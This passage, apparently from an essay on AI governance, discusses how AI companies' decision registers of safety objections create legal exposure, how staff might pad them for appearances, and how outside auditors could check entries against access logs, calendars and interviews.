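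Legal exposure is a harder problem. If B8 later caused serious damage, the entry saying that Dunmore overrode a warning would be among the first documents a claimant's lawyer requested. Brackley's own lawyers might then advise people to raise objections by phone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should judge how someone decided, not how things turned out, and that a good record defends a reasonable decision. That may be true of a careful review, but a jury that knows about the damage could be less forgiving. They also accept that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend. According to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm under one of California's new laws. Legislators could offset some of the legal risk by offering similar credit for decision records written in advance.

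People may also write the register to impress whoever reads it. They might settle a decision informally, then add an objection and a thoughtful reply to the register. They might list the chief executive as the decision-maker when the head of research had already decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to produce fluent answers that nobody can check. They want an outside supervisor to keep the raw logs behind companies' published figures and to audit a sample of decisions.

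The company's ordinary records make such a check possible. An auditor could compare the times of the objection and the approval, see who ordered access to the model to be opened, and ask the people who objected, in private, whether the entry matches what they remember. A misleading entry is hard to reconcile with the access logs, the calendars and those people's memories. An absence of objections also deserves attention. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a Talmudic rule under which an accused person went free if every judge voted guilty, because a court in which nobody defended the accused had stopped looking for reasons to acquit. If Brackley's register listed two hundred decisions and no objections, an auditor should begin by asking the safety staff what happens to people who object.
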